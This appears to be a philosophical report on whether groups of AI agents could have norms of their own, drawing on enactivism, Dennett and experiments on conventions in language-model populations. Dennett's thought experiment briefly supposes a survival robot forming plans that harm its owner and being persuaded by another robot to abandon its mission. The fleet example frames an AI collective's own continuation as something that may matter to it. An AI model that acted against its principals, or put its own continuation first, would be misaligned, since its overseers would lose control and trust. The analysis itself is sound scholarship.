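# Intrinsic and designer-given norms in groups of AI agents

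## What it means for a norm to be a system's own

A norm is a standard against which an outcome counts as a success or a failure. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has failed by the householder's standard, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat. It has only a *designer-derived norm*, which holds for a system because someone else built, trained or instructed it to meet that standard. A long tradition in philosophy and biology holds that frost in the same house is bad for a plant, whether or not anybody wanted the plant to live. On this view, the plant has an *intrinsic norm*, which holds for a system because of what that system needs in order to go on existing, whatever an observer or designer wants.

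Several interacting AI agents, considered as one candidate system, form a *collective*. Today's collectives have an *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the system and supplies its computing, access and objectives, so every norm in the collective appears to be the operator's. Whether this is right matters because, if a collective has an intrinsic norm, events can go well or badly for the collective itself, and not just for the people who use it. Its own needs would then explain some of the conduct that would otherwise be attributed to its makers' aims.

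### Why a bacterium can fail and a planet cannot

If an astronomer finds Mercury off its predicted path, the prediction was wrong, because a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use the example of a planet in *Defining Agency*, where they count norms among three conditions of agency. They argue that universal laws alone never yield a norm, because the laws cover whatever happens and so nothing can violate them.

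A bacterium obeys physical laws but can still fail. *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar by changing how its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, rotate as the sugar concentration around it rises or falls. It registers only whether there is more or less sugar than a moment ago, and has no map or access to its own position. Suppose it ends up in water without sugar. Every molecule in the cell still behaves as chemistry requires, but the reactions that keep the cell going will stop for lack of material. The swim was a failure relative to the cell's continuation. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for cases this simple, and this report does the same for convenience.

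A sceptic will say that when a cell stops, only observers judge this to be a failure. The dispute about intrinsic norms comes from that objection.

### Kant's tree, Jonas's metabolism

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant looked for purposes inside the organism. He refused to explain one natural thing by its use to another, such as rivers by their use to sailors. He called an organism a *natural purpose*, which he defined, in Weber and Varela's translation (*Life after Kant*, 2002), as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself".

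Kant's example was a tree, which produces other trees and so continues its species, takes in matter to build itself up as an individual, and has parts that keep one another alive, as leaves feed the trunk that carries them. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, draw two criteria from Kant's discussion. Each part must exist for the sake of the others and of the whole, and the parts must also produce one another. A watch meets only the first, because its spring exists to drive the hands but does not make the other parts. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll later described the same contrast in terms of how watches and animals are built. A watchmaker has to make the parts first and then fit them to a centre, while an animal grows outwards from a single cell.

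Kant thought that human minds cannot help judging organisms, such as trees, to have purposes. He left undecided whether organisms really have them.

Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher, made the bolder claim that metabolism gives an organism a purpose of its own. An organism survives only by continually replacing the matter it is made of, he observed, whereas a machine can stand idle and still exist. In his view, a torpedo that steers itself towards its target has no purpose, even though it has sensors, a rudder and a feedback loop between them, because it contains no subject for whom anything is at stake.

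Jonas made a second point, about identity, that matters a great deal for collectives. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" because somebody works there. Jonas held that every artifact gets its identity from people in this way, and keeps it only as long as they remember the thing and treat it as one thing. An organism, in his view, has an identity of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues support this contrast with a regress argument. If every identity had to be given by someone, that someone would need another to give them theirs, and so on without end, so some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without help. This is a good argument that some systems have identities of their own, but it does not show that only organisms do, or that something people put together could never come to have one.

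### Autopoiesis, autonomy and precariousness

Jonas had no theory of how matter could do this. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed one in Santiago in the early 1970s. They used the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for a network of processes that regenerates its own components and its own boundary. The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of and the membrane that holds them together. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the metabolism would stop.

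Weber and Varela combined the biology and the philosophy into an account of purpose for the *enactive approach*, the school in cognitive science that grounds mind and agency in the self-maintaining organisation of living things. They argue that a system that produces itself has one basic purpose, which is to maintain its own identity. A second purpose follows from the first, because the surroundings now have a value they lacked before. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims up the sucrose gradient and its metabolism uses the molecule to keep the cell going.

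*Living systems*, a comparison of the two schools, points out that the original theory of autopoiesis contained no purposes. It took natural phenomena to occur without goals and without any standard of good or harm, and enactivists imported both from Jonas. A description of a chemical loop, however circular, does not contain an "ought". Weber and Varela appeal to experience to fill this gap. They argue that we know from the inside what it is to want to go on living, and so can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a poison. Froese and Ziemke grant that a meaningful perspective does not follow logically from a precarious metabolism, and they ask readers to judge the claim by the coherence it gives to the theory. That is a reasonable defence for bacteria, which are our distant relatives. We have no such kinship with a collective of programs, so we have to judge whether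 its norms are its own by how it is organised.

Two further terms describe organisation without tying it to chemistry. *Autonomy*, in the enactive sense, is an organisation of processes that depend on one another for their continuation and so define a system of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues give a usable criterion: every process in the network depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. A cell passes, and autopoiesis is one way of passing, but the notion is broader. Varela complained in the late 1970s that people who called social institutions autopoietic were confusing the two ideas; he was content to call the immune system, the nervous system and even social systems autonomous. A collective of AI agents therefore has a chance of counting as autonomous in principle, with no membrane to show. (Software companies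 also call a program "autonomous" when it works without supervision. That is a different and much weaker property.)

A system is *precarious* if its processes would run down without its own continuing activity. If a cell's metabolism stops, nothing rebuilds the membrane, and the contents leak out. A stone is not precarious, since it persists without doing anything. A system can be precarious without having *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect that it is nearing breakdown and change its behavior in time to prevent it.

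### The argument against norms in AI systems

The enactive case against AI systems with norms of their own comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has norms of its own only if its existence depends on what it does.
2. Other people build, power and instruct AI systems.
3. So the norms that AI systems meet belong to those other people.

The first premise comes from Jonas and the theory of autopoiesis. For the second, Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot whose designer gave it two inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affect how the robot moves, but the labels are the designer's. Froese and Ziemke argue that it is at best a metaphor to say that the robot drinks because it wants to avoid thirst.

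Their paper predates language models, but more recent work still defends its premise. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of evaluation come from the agent. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, the program finds out whether a course of action worked over time, but the criteria come from outside because a designer writes the reward function. Language models do worse on both counts, according to Rafiee and Sutton, since they learn by imitating human text and rely on external signals of whether an answer was good. The claim about self-evaluation is open to dispute, now that agents test their own code before handing it over. Even then, the criteria are not the agent's own, because somebody else decided that passing the tests counts as success.

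Rafiee and Sutton also consider programs that reward themselves for learning progress, and still conclude that autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". Their paper is conceptual, without experiments, and is about single agents. It also leaves open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. Candidates are battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that if others build, power and instruct a system, its existence does not depend on what it does. Froese and Ziemke make this claim about robots, arguing that a robot that runs out of energy is still the same robot because its identity lies in an arrangement of matter that the designer imposed.

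The link is doubtful as a general rule, though. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a mother cat warming her young. The kitten does nothing to produce the warmth, but the warmth satisfies a norm of the kitten's own, set by the temperatures at which kittens survive. Kittens also owe their existence and food to others, so making a thing or supplying what it needs isn't enough to take its norms away. If premise 2 counts against a system having its own norms, as enactivists think, the reason must be that the system is instructed, or that the supplied system would exist whatever it did.

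To judge a real collective, one first has to name the system and the norm in question, because the argument has nothing to work on otherwise. After that the steps divide by the part of the argument they put under strain:

- Premise 1 depends on what counts as existing by one's own activity. The tests for self-regulation and for metabolism bear on it, as do the comparison with digital organisms and the rival view that norms come from a history of selection.
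- Premise 2 is a claim of fact about each collective. One checks it by tracing where the norm came from, who owns the collective, and what the operator can withdraw, change or restore.
- The link between premise 2 and the conclusion meets its hardest cases in firms, which people found and staff, and in agents that pay for their own computing.

### The example fleet

An invented case, the *example fleet*, will illustrate all of these steps. Its figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The fleet consists of 40 language-model agents that do software jobs for paying customers. Computing costs $10 a day per agent, or $400 a day in total. Income averages $440 a day, which leaves a daily surplus of $1 per agent. The treasury holds $12,000, enough to pay for 30 days of computing without any income. The fleet comes in three versions.

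| Version | When money runs short | Changes among the agents |
|---|---|---|
| A | The operator tops up the treasury | None |
| B | Nobody tops it up, and the fleet stops when it is empty | None |
| C | As in B | Each month altered copies of the ten highest earners replace the ten lowest |

If income falls to $300 a day, the fleet loses $100 a day. In version A the operator covers the loss and the agents carry on as before, so the loss harms the operator. In version B the treasury is empty after 120 days and the fleet stops. The agents, their instructions and their customers may be identical in both versions; only the rule about money differs. Version A poses no problem for the enactive argument, but version B does, because the fleet's continuation depends on what it does, as premise 1 requires, and premise 2 is still true of it, since people built it and told it to sell software. Version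 C adds a history in which earning more explains why some kinds of agent are still there. Theorists of function and enactivists disagree about whether that history matters at all.

Version B is also an imperfect match for a bacterium. A starved bacterium falls apart, but the fleet's 40 agents may still exist as files after it stops. Anyone with access to those files and $400 could run the whole fleet again for a day.

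## Naming the system and the norm to be judged

Suppose one agent in the example fleet earns $6 a day but costs $10 a day to run, so closing it down would save the fleet $4 a day. If that agent has norms of its own, closing it is a failure by those norms but a gain for the fleet. In version A, where the operator covers the fleet's losses, the operator may be better off without the fleet altogether. To judge whether the closure went well, we must first specify whether the system is one agent, the group, or the group together with its operator. We must also specify the norm, since even a single agent is subject to several, and they can have different origins.

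### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde began from a plain description of an agent, as a system that does something by itself in an environment according to some goal or norm. Barandiaran and colleagues turned this into three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is a source of its dealings with the environment and does not merely undergo them.
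- *Normativity*: the system regulates those dealings by norms that come from its own organisation.

They applied the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
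| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas lacks individuality because only the container holds it together. Osmosis may benefit the cell, but the cell does not drive it. The tremor comes from the person's own body but serves none of that person's norms.

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. One proposal is that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird steers while the wind does nearly all the work. Another looks for the side whose changes come first and predict changes in the other. That would hardly separate a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since after the first split second the two bodies move in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, *modulation*. Let S be the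 state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that shape how they affect each other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q, for a limited time T

The equations for S and E are symmetrical because each side changes the other. The equation for p breaks the symmetry because, for a while, the system's own state alters some of the conditions under which the two sides interact. The diver uses their muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls them down.

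The kitten is the most instructive case for judging intrinsic norms because it has a norm at stake without being the agent. Similarly, a collective whose operator does all the steering could fail to be an agent, yet events could still go well or badly for it. In the Parkinson's disease case, the "no" in the table applies only to the tremor, since the person has plenty of norms. The formal definition defines a system as an agent with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, so the judge has to name the interaction as well as the system.

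### Where the system stops

Tomczyk (2024) reports in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the philosopher Fred Cummins redrew the boundary in the kitten's case. If the whole cat family is one system, the movement that warms the kitten starts inside it, and all three conditions hold. Tomczyk concludes that observers may draw the boundary differently depending on what they want to study.

That freedom to set the boundary is risky when the system being judged is a collective of AI agents. If a judge widens the boundary to include the operator, every norm the operator imposed counts as internal. The collective then passes a test it would have failed on its own, although the agents have not changed.

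Barandiaran and colleagues use mutual dependence to define autonomy, and this criterion limits what can be chosen as the system. A process that supports the network without depending on it belongs to the environment. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but does not depend on it, so sunlight is outside the system. The mother cat is also outside by this criterion, because she would survive without the kitten.

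### Flocks, ant colonies and bodies

None of the conditions mentions a membrane or a metabolism, so groups are not ruled out in advance. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, distinguish three kinds of system that are easily confused. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents interact, but the group is not an agent. A *multi-system agent* is an agent whose parts are not agents. In a *multi-agent agent*, both the group and its members are agents, and they call only this genuine collective agency.

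Engineers call a set of communicating programs a multi-agent system, but on the enactive view neither the programs nor the group they form are agents. They have boundaries only because somebody outside defines them, and their goals do not serve their own persistence. Stapleton and Froese allow that someone might build a group that meets the conditions for agency. The builder would have to solve the problem of *second-order emergence*, in which the programs' interactions produce some joint behaviour and this behaviour provides the conditions for a new agent. The group would then be a multi-system agent, because the programs in it would still not be agents themselves.

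They wrote before language models, but enactivists have not changed their verdict on the members. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises work by Barandiaran and Almendros, who concluded that current language models are not agents. If that is right, the example fleet could at best be a multi-system agent. That would be enough for it to have intrinsic norms, because the question is about the group, whose members need not have any of their own.

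Stapleton and Froese then test a flock of birds. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and steers towards the centre of the flock. Stapleton and Froese do not rule out that such a flock is an individual, since the pattern exists whether or not anyone is watching. They also think its movement probably comes more from within than from outside. But the flock fails on normativity. It exists only while the birds follow all three rules, with no intermediate state, so it cannot be in better or worse condition. It also cannot act to save itself, because it could do so only by changing the rules that make it a flock.

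This argument depends on the simulation being simple. A hawk can stretch a real flock thin before the flock scatters, and a thin flock is presumably closer to breaking up than a dense one. But if the birds then close up, the same rules explain why, without anything responding to the condition of the flock as a whole.

An ant colony responds to changes in its food levels, its nest temperature and the threat from intruders. These conditions belong to the whole colony and vary by degrees. As they vary, the ants change what they do, which keeps the colony within the range in which it can survive. The colony also has a boundary, with chemical markers that identify members and specialised ants that guard the entrances. It raises new ants for particular roles, and individual ants cannot live alone. When intruders attack, some ants die for the nest. Stapleton and Froese consider the colony the clearest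 example of a group agent made up of agents. Their one reservation is that it is held together by behaviour rather than as a single body, so it can move to a new site only if every ant walks there.

The human body has the opposite problem. It is so tightly integrated that it can make some of its cells destroy themselves, which makes it doubtful whether a cell still acts on its own norms. Stapleton and Froese therefore place flocks, colonies and bodies on a spectrum and hold that agency comes in degrees. Groups vary in how far they are individuals, originate their own actions, and are guided by their own needs.

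Not all of their examples show that something can be partly an agent. A lizard that plays dead until the cat loses interest, or a bacterium that drifts between swims, shows only that an agent can pause. The comparison of flock, colony and body is better evidence, because the three are organised differently.

They add that agency may be visible only on the right time-scale. Plants look passive until a sped-up film shows them climbing and strangling their neighbours. Over a single afternoon, the example fleet would look like 40 separate contractors. If version B began to lose money, the group's trouble would show only over the months it took to empty the treasury.

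### Groups of people

Tomczyk applies the three conditions to groups of people and finds that some groups meet them. On her account, the members create and maintain the group by interacting through language, and the norms that guide the group form in the same process, so no outsider has to supply them.

She also reports an objection from John Mingers, a critic of such theories, that a group does not make its members the way a cell makes its components. People come from biological reproduction, can leave a group when they like and often belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the components. Mingers replied that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from the people who communicate.

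Tomczyk keeps her favourable verdict on human groups but concedes that their living members are directly responsible for the group's meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. She leaves wholly artificial systems to a separate treatment, though she does not rule out that one might qualify some day. The members of a collective of language models interact through language but are not alive, so her verdict on human groups cannot simply carry over to it.

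One of her examples is the queue, which she takes from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. People in a queue wait their turn because of a norm that the queue sustains and that none of them could impose alone. This is good evidence that a group can influence its members, but not that the group needs anything. A queue stops existing when the ticket office shuts and everyone goes home, and this is not bad for the queue. Tomczyk herself finds it difficult to ascribe a goal to a queue.

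### Conventions that nobody wrote

The rule of the queue is an *emergent norm*, which arises from the members' dealings with one another without anyone setting it for the group. A judge's most likely mistake is to take an emergent norm for an intrinsic one, because neither needs an author. What makes a norm intrinsic is the system's needs, regardless of how the norm came about. Populations of language models now provide a well-studied case of norms that emerge without serving any such need.

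In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a *naming game*. The simulation repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games and its score in them. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a population. The scoring did not reward agreement across the population.

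The populations still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, they did so by about round 15. Only those using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Populations also leaned towards M when the choice was between Q and M, even though agents without any history picked each letter about half the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in one of the Llama models. After a match in its first game an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched, which favours neither letter. The difference between the letters appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. The preference for M therefore lies in how each agent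 responds to certain histories, which a test of agents without a history cannot reveal, and explaining it does not require supposing that the group needs anything.

The conventions could also be hard to dislodge. The researchers took populations that had settled on one letter and added agents that always gave the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. Even when a convention survives opposition from half the population, its persistence does not show that the population needs it, just as a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push does not need to be there.

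Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these norms emerged at all. They object that the simulation code restricts an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes later matches more likely. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy.

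In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that if agents kept to their first successful choice, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was one player. This is a fairly good reply to the charge that the models were reproducing known results about populations, though they may still have learned from training how to match a partner.

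Whether a norm is intrinsic does not depend on who is right. Flint Ashery and colleagues call coordination "emergent" when agents with purely local incentives produce it across the population without any central institution. A population can meet that definition without needing anything. Theirs would have carried on if every agent had said Q instead of M. It would also have carried on if the agents had never agreed, because an agent with the worst possible record, minus 250 points over five games, is as likely as any other to get the next turn.

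In later experiments, agents often failed to agree. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reports on language-model agents that interact over networks. Within about 200 rounds, the typical run was down to three or fewer conventions, but only a minority of runs had reached a single one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes simulations of up to 100,000 rounds and classes populations that had not agreed by then as "non-converged". These populations failed by the experimenters' standard, but they still ran for the full length of the simulation.

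*Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes collectives of language models as a test-bed for research on artificial life. It lists norm formation among the things such collectives can already exhibit, but autonomy among the properties whose importance for life-like behaviour has yet to be tested.

### The example fleet's boundary and its norms

The boundary of the example fleet could run around the 40 agents and the treasury, or it could take in the operator as well.

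The narrow boundary fits the criterion of mutual dependence well. The agents can run only while the treasury pays for their computing, and their earnings are its only source of money. Customers and the computing supplier support this loop but would continue without the fleet, so they belong to its environment.

Whether the operator belongs inside the system depends partly on whether the operator needs the fleet. A large company that tops up the treasury from other income does not need it and stays outside. Someone who lived on the fleet's $40 daily surplus would depend on the fleet, and in version A the fleet would also depend on that person. The wide boundary would then contain a real unit, but its needs would include the operator's food and rent. As in the groups Tomczyk describes, its norms would come at least partly from a living member, so a favourable verdict on it would be little evidence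 about the agents. The narrow boundary is therefore the right one for asking whether the AI collective has norms of its own.

Several norms apply within and around the system. The last column of the table shows what happens in version B when someone breaks one.

| Norm | Whose norm it is | How it arose | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the code pass the customer's tests | A single agent's | The operator's instructions | The fleet loses the fee for that job |
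| Mark finished work with the word "ready" | The agents' among themselves | Repeated handovers between agents | The agents settle on another word |
| Keep money in the treasury | The group's | The running cost of $400 a day | The fleet stops |
| Earn a return on the money invested | The operator's | The operator's plans | The operator is out of pocket |

The treasury norm is the candidate intrinsic norm because the fleet's continuation depends on it directly. It is not a candidate in version A, because the operator makes up any shortfall.

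The word "ready" is an emergent norm like those of the naming game, and "done" would work as well. Having some shared word may matter more than which word it is. Suppose that without one, the time agents waste on muddled handovers costs the fleet an eighth of its income. Income falls from $440 to $385 a day, which is $15 less than the computing costs, and in version B the treasury is empty after 800 days. The fleet would then need a shared word, though not any particular one, and only because it needs the money.

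The operator might also write "never let the treasury run dry" into every agent's instructions. The agents would then have a designer-derived norm with the same content as the group's candidate intrinsic norm. If the operator deleted the instruction, the computing would still cost $400 a day, and version B would still stop when the money ran out.

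## Tracing where the norm came from

An operator who tells the fleet's agents to keep money in the treasury is supplying a norm, and it is tempting to conclude that the norm can never become the fleet's own. Teachers supply norms too, though, and few people think that a grown violinist still plays in tune only by her teacher's standards. The claim that a supplied objective always remains the supplier's runs together three questions:

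1. Who first specified the norm?
2. Who can change it now?
3. What happens to the system if it fails to meet the norm?

The answers can conflict. Suppose a biologist deletes the gene that lets a bacterium make an amino acid it needs. The cell must then take in that amino acid from its surroundings. The biologist created this need on purpose and could remove it by putting the gene back. But if the dish runs out of the amino acid, the cell stops growing and eventually dies, while the biologist loses only an afternoon's work.

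| Norm | Who first specified it? | Who can change it now? | What happens to the system if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat keeps the house at 18°C | The householder | The householder | Nothing |
| An ordinary bacterium finds sugar | Nobody | Nobody, short of altering the cell | It runs down |
| The altered bacterium finds the amino acid | The biologist | The biologist | It runs down |

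The cell dies without sugar, and it also dies without the amino acid that the biologist engineered it to need. If a norm's origin settled whose norm it is, the first need would be the cell's own and the second would be the biologist's, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks origin does settle this can reply that the biologist only modified an organism that already had norms. The harder case is a thing that had no norms until somebody designed it.

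### The case for origin

Philosophers developed the argument from origin mainly for meaning. They call the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence is, *intentionality*. John Searle distinguished *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality, which a system has in itself, from *derived* intentionality, which a thing has only because people interpret it. Keshet (2026) uses this distinction against language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A person who sees a dog in a yard has a thought about the dog, and it means something to them. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a wrong reading only means that the thermometer is broken.

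Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models derive their meanings indirectly, through several steps. Written words get their meaning from the people who write them, and a model gets its meanings from the written words it trains on. When a model writes out intermediate steps and continues from them, its output also depends on text whose meaning was already derived.

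Froese and Ziemke make the corresponding argument about goals. The AI researcher Stan Franklin had written that any autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, has one overriding concern: what to do next. Froese and Ziemke answer that the thermostat's agenda is its designer's, so it has concerns only in a metaphorical sense. Some engineers give a robot a "value system", an internal signal that marks some states as good or bad and adjusts the robot's behaviour accordingly. Froese and Ziemke think this only complicates the path from the sensors to the motors. They borrow the point from Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, who argued that if a program's facts are meaningless, adding more facts about which ones are relevant does not help.

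All of this assumes that our own thoughts and goals are not derived in the same way. Keshet stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality consists of and allows that it may be physical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea of original intentionality, attacked the assumption with a story about a robot.

### Dennett's survival robot

Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years, and the person's descendants may not provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway through it, so the person designs a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move out of danger.

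Other people may have had the same idea, so the robot has to compete with other robots for supplies and sometimes cooperate with them. Because its owner is unconscious, it also has to form its own plans. Dennett added that some of these plans might harm the owner. Another robot might even persuade this one to give up its mission.

Anyone who believes in original intentionality has to say that the robot has none, however well it plans, because everything it does derives from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett replied that they must then say the same about people. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that bodies are survival machines for genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot react to events quickly or intelligently, and they last only because they have built bodies that can. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complained that philosophers dismissed this as too radical although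 the biology was uncontroversial. Biologists agree, he wrote, that bodies come from a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes.

Dennett concluded that nobody has original intentionality, but the parallel between organisms and programs can also support the opposite view. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that simple organisms face the same objection as programs, that the meaning of their behaviour lies in the observer's head. Yet meaning for the organism itself evolved from beings without consciousness, so it might develop in artificial systems too. This argues that some program could have concerns of its own, but it doesn't help us decide which.

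There is an obvious way to resist Dennett. Evolution has no foresight, as he readily admitted, and genes have no wishes, so one could say that a goal is derived only when it comes from a mind that had goals first. That rescues human purposes and still excludes the robot's. The price is that two robots alike in every part would differ if an engineer had built one while the other had come together by some wild accident. The accidental robot could have norms of its own and the engineered one could not, although they would need the same things and break down in the same conditions. (Theorists who trace norms to a history of selection do think that the past can matter in roughly this way.)

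### Dependence instead of ancestry

Enactivists instead set aside the question of ancestry. Froese and Ziemke, following Jonas, call an organism's way of existing "being by doing", because it has to keep acting in order to exist. On this view, a person's need for food is their own because they would die without it, whether genes, a god or a laboratory made them that way. Genes may explain why we have the needs we do, but that doesn't mean the needs belong to the genes.

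On the enactive account, the mission to protect the sleeper was never the robot's own norm, because the robot can walk on as before if the capsule fails in 2200 and the sleeper dies. Whether its need for energy is its own norm is less clear. Froese and Ziemke would say that a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. Over four centuries, however, an idle machine corrodes and its joints seize up. If the robot has to gather energy and repair itself to still exist in 2401, its existence depends on what it does, much as a cell's does, only more slowly.

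The same distinction applies to human beings. Someone who has no children does badly by the standard of the genes but may live a long and happy life, whereas someone who stops eating dies. For robots and people alike, we can separate what serves the maker from what the thing itself needs by looking at what it depends on now. Dennett's parallel between robots and people therefore still holds, but it no longer shows that neither can have norms of their own.

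The enactive answer does less well against Dennett's argument about meaning. A frog will snap up a lead pellet tossed past it. We can read this as the frog's eye wrongly signaling a fly or correctly signaling a small, dark, moving object. Dennett held that when two readings of a signal both fit its function well, no deeper fact determines which is right. The frog's dependence on food explains why a diet of pellets is bad for it, but not what the signal meant. This is a gap in a theory of the mind, but it matters less for judging norms, because the frog needs food on either reading. One can therefore ask whether a collective has norms of its own without first deciding whether its agents' words have original meaning.

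Dennett could still insist that "bad for the frog" is only a useful way of talking. This general sceptical objection applies to both frogs and fleets.

### How language models fare

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by the three conditions of agency, and their reasons go beyond the fact that somebody built the models.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model lacks individuality because it does not produce or sustain itself, and people have to keep it running. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the trained network, which is a fixed set of operations, or the text that passes through those operations. The hardware underneath works the same way whatever it processes, and even when it processes nothing.

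Barandiaran and Almendros also conclude that language models lack normativity. A language model is not precarious, so nothing in its operation puts it at risk. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the *loss function*, which they regard as wholly external to the model's operations. They add that a model does not notice its own mistakes unless somebody asks about them. This evidence is weaker than the absence of risk, because they also describe newer "reasoning" models that routinely review and revise their plans, and because a model that catches its own errors may still be applying somebody else's standard.

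They hesitate over whether a model meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A model only responds to a prompt, which counts against it. But each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can partly shape what it responds to.

Engineers have extended this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. Developers give models similar aids, such as stored summaries of earlier work, prompts that make them plan, and rounds of self-criticism. Tools such as web browsers and programming consoles let a model act on other systems and define its surroundings. In multi-agent systems, models evaluate one another's results and select among them.

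Barandiaran and Almendros say these additions strengthen the case for asymmetry but leave the other two conditions unmet. They discuss multi-agent arrangements as a way to complete more tasks, but do not ask whether the group might meet conditions that its members fail. They also worry that small errors accumulate when no human is watching. A cake recipe carried out with 98% accuracy can still end with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Making agents far more reliable would not change the conclusion about normativity, since a competent agent has no more to lose from a ruined cake than a clumsy one.

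In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach the same conclusion about newer systems that manage calendars or prepare presentations on request. They call the output of language models "purpose-structured" because the models learned from text that people wrote for purposes, but they say the models themselves are not purposeful.

However, the theory behind these verdicts allows a norm to originate outside the agent that holds it. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that people have norms beyond staying alive, because a person's habits support one another and form an identity that the person then acts to preserve. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a sentence correctly. People learn the standards of good philosophy from teachers and books. So even on the enactive view, an objective supplied by others can become an agent's own, provided the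 agent's identity comes to depend on it.

### Is a reward the agent's own standard?

Reinforcement learning gives programs something like habits, and its defenders can claim that it also gives them standards. Rafiee and Sutton place reinforcement learning at the top of a scale of self-evaluation. A program that learns to label photographs cannot tell whether a label is right until it sees the label a person gave. A thermostat or an autopilot can at least measure, at each moment, how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner judges a whole course of action by what it led to. Suppose an agent in the example fleet spends an hour reading a customer's documentation before it writes any code. If the finished job earns a high reward, the agent learns that the reading was worthwhile, even though it produced nothing during that hour.

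Rafiee and Sutton count this as part of normativity, but they say the standard is not the agent's own because it comes from outside the agent.

By itself, this is an argument from origin. Nobody chooses to find sugar sweet or burns painful, and we don't conclude that pleasure and pain belong to somebody else. An advocate of reward can therefore argue that a learner's behaviour is organised around its reward just as an animal's is organised around pleasure. The philosopher Fred Dretske took a related view of meaning. He thought that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it left the workshop, but might acquire it by learning. His critic Jerry Fodor objected that this needs a sharp line between the learning period and what follows.

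The better reason to deny that reward is an intrinsic norm comes from the third question. A program that learns chess by reward may lose ten thousand games. The losses change its parameters, and therefore how it plays, but they don't threaten its existence. Many language models are even less connected to their reward, because their parameters stay fixed between rounds of training. If a model receives no reward while customers use it, reward cannot be what makes things go well or badly for it then.

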